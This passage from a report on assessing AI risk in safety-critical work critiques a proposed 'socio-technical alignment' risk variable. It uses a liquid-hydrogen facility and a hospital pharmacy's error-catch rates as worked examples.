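The remaining staff may also need new skills. Adelard expects some operators to become supervisors who must recognise when an AI is going wrong and work out why. An assessor who relies on this supervision as a safety measure should first check that the supervisors have been trained for it.

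### A missing variable?

A careful team may still lack a good way to quantify the relationship between people and AI. The team can use STPA to identify that a pharmacist might ignore a warning, but not to estimate how often. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) reviewed standards, textbooks and research on risk, and found no formula that explicitly includes how well people, technology and the organisation fit together. The review was selective, but the gap it describes matches the miners' difficulty with FMECA.

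One proposal is to add a variable called socio-technical alignment to the usual combination of scenarios, likelihoods and consequences. Its value ranges from 0 to 2, where 1 leaves the risk unchanged, lower values reduce it and higher values increase it. Assessors would estimate the value from how transparent the AI is, how competent the operators are and how much they trust it, and how good the organisation's training and safety culture are.

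Flehmig and colleagues give the example of a facility that supplies ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI predicts whether escaping gas will reach a flammable concentration in 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. The designers then add one safeguard that monitors the AI and another that checks its input data. In a conventional assessment, these safeguards lower the risk because they reduce the number of missed warnings. But the operators must now understand a more complicated system. If the monitor's output conflicts with the AI's, or both conflict with the operators' own judgment, the operators may lose time deciding which to trust. Flehmig and colleagues conclude that the safeguards could therefore raise the overall risk.

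This is a useful warning, but the variable is not ready for use. Flehmig and colleagues say that their example doesn't validate it, and that they still have to work out how to measure and weight its parts. Its range also looks too narrow. If the variable works as an ordinary multiplier, it can at most double the risk, but in the gas tank example, like-for-like substitution gave an accident frequency about sixteen times too low.

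They also accept that the conventional formula can already reflect these influences indirectly, through its probabilities. Where an organisation can measure those probabilities, it seems better to account for the influences there. The pharmacist's measured catch rate already includes the effects of training, trust and workload, so multiplying the result by a score for the same things would count them twice.

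A hydrogen leak is too rare and dangerous to measure in this way, although operators can practise on a simulator. The assessor can also try a range of values and see whether the decision changes. In the pharmacy, a catch rate of 80% for flagged errors gives 48 missed errors and a rate of 98% gives 14, compared with 20 under the old system. If the hospital has no evidence to rule out a rate as low as 80%, it isn't ready to let the AI decide which prescriptions the pharmacist sees. It could still have the AI flag prescriptions while the pharmacist keeps checking all of them.
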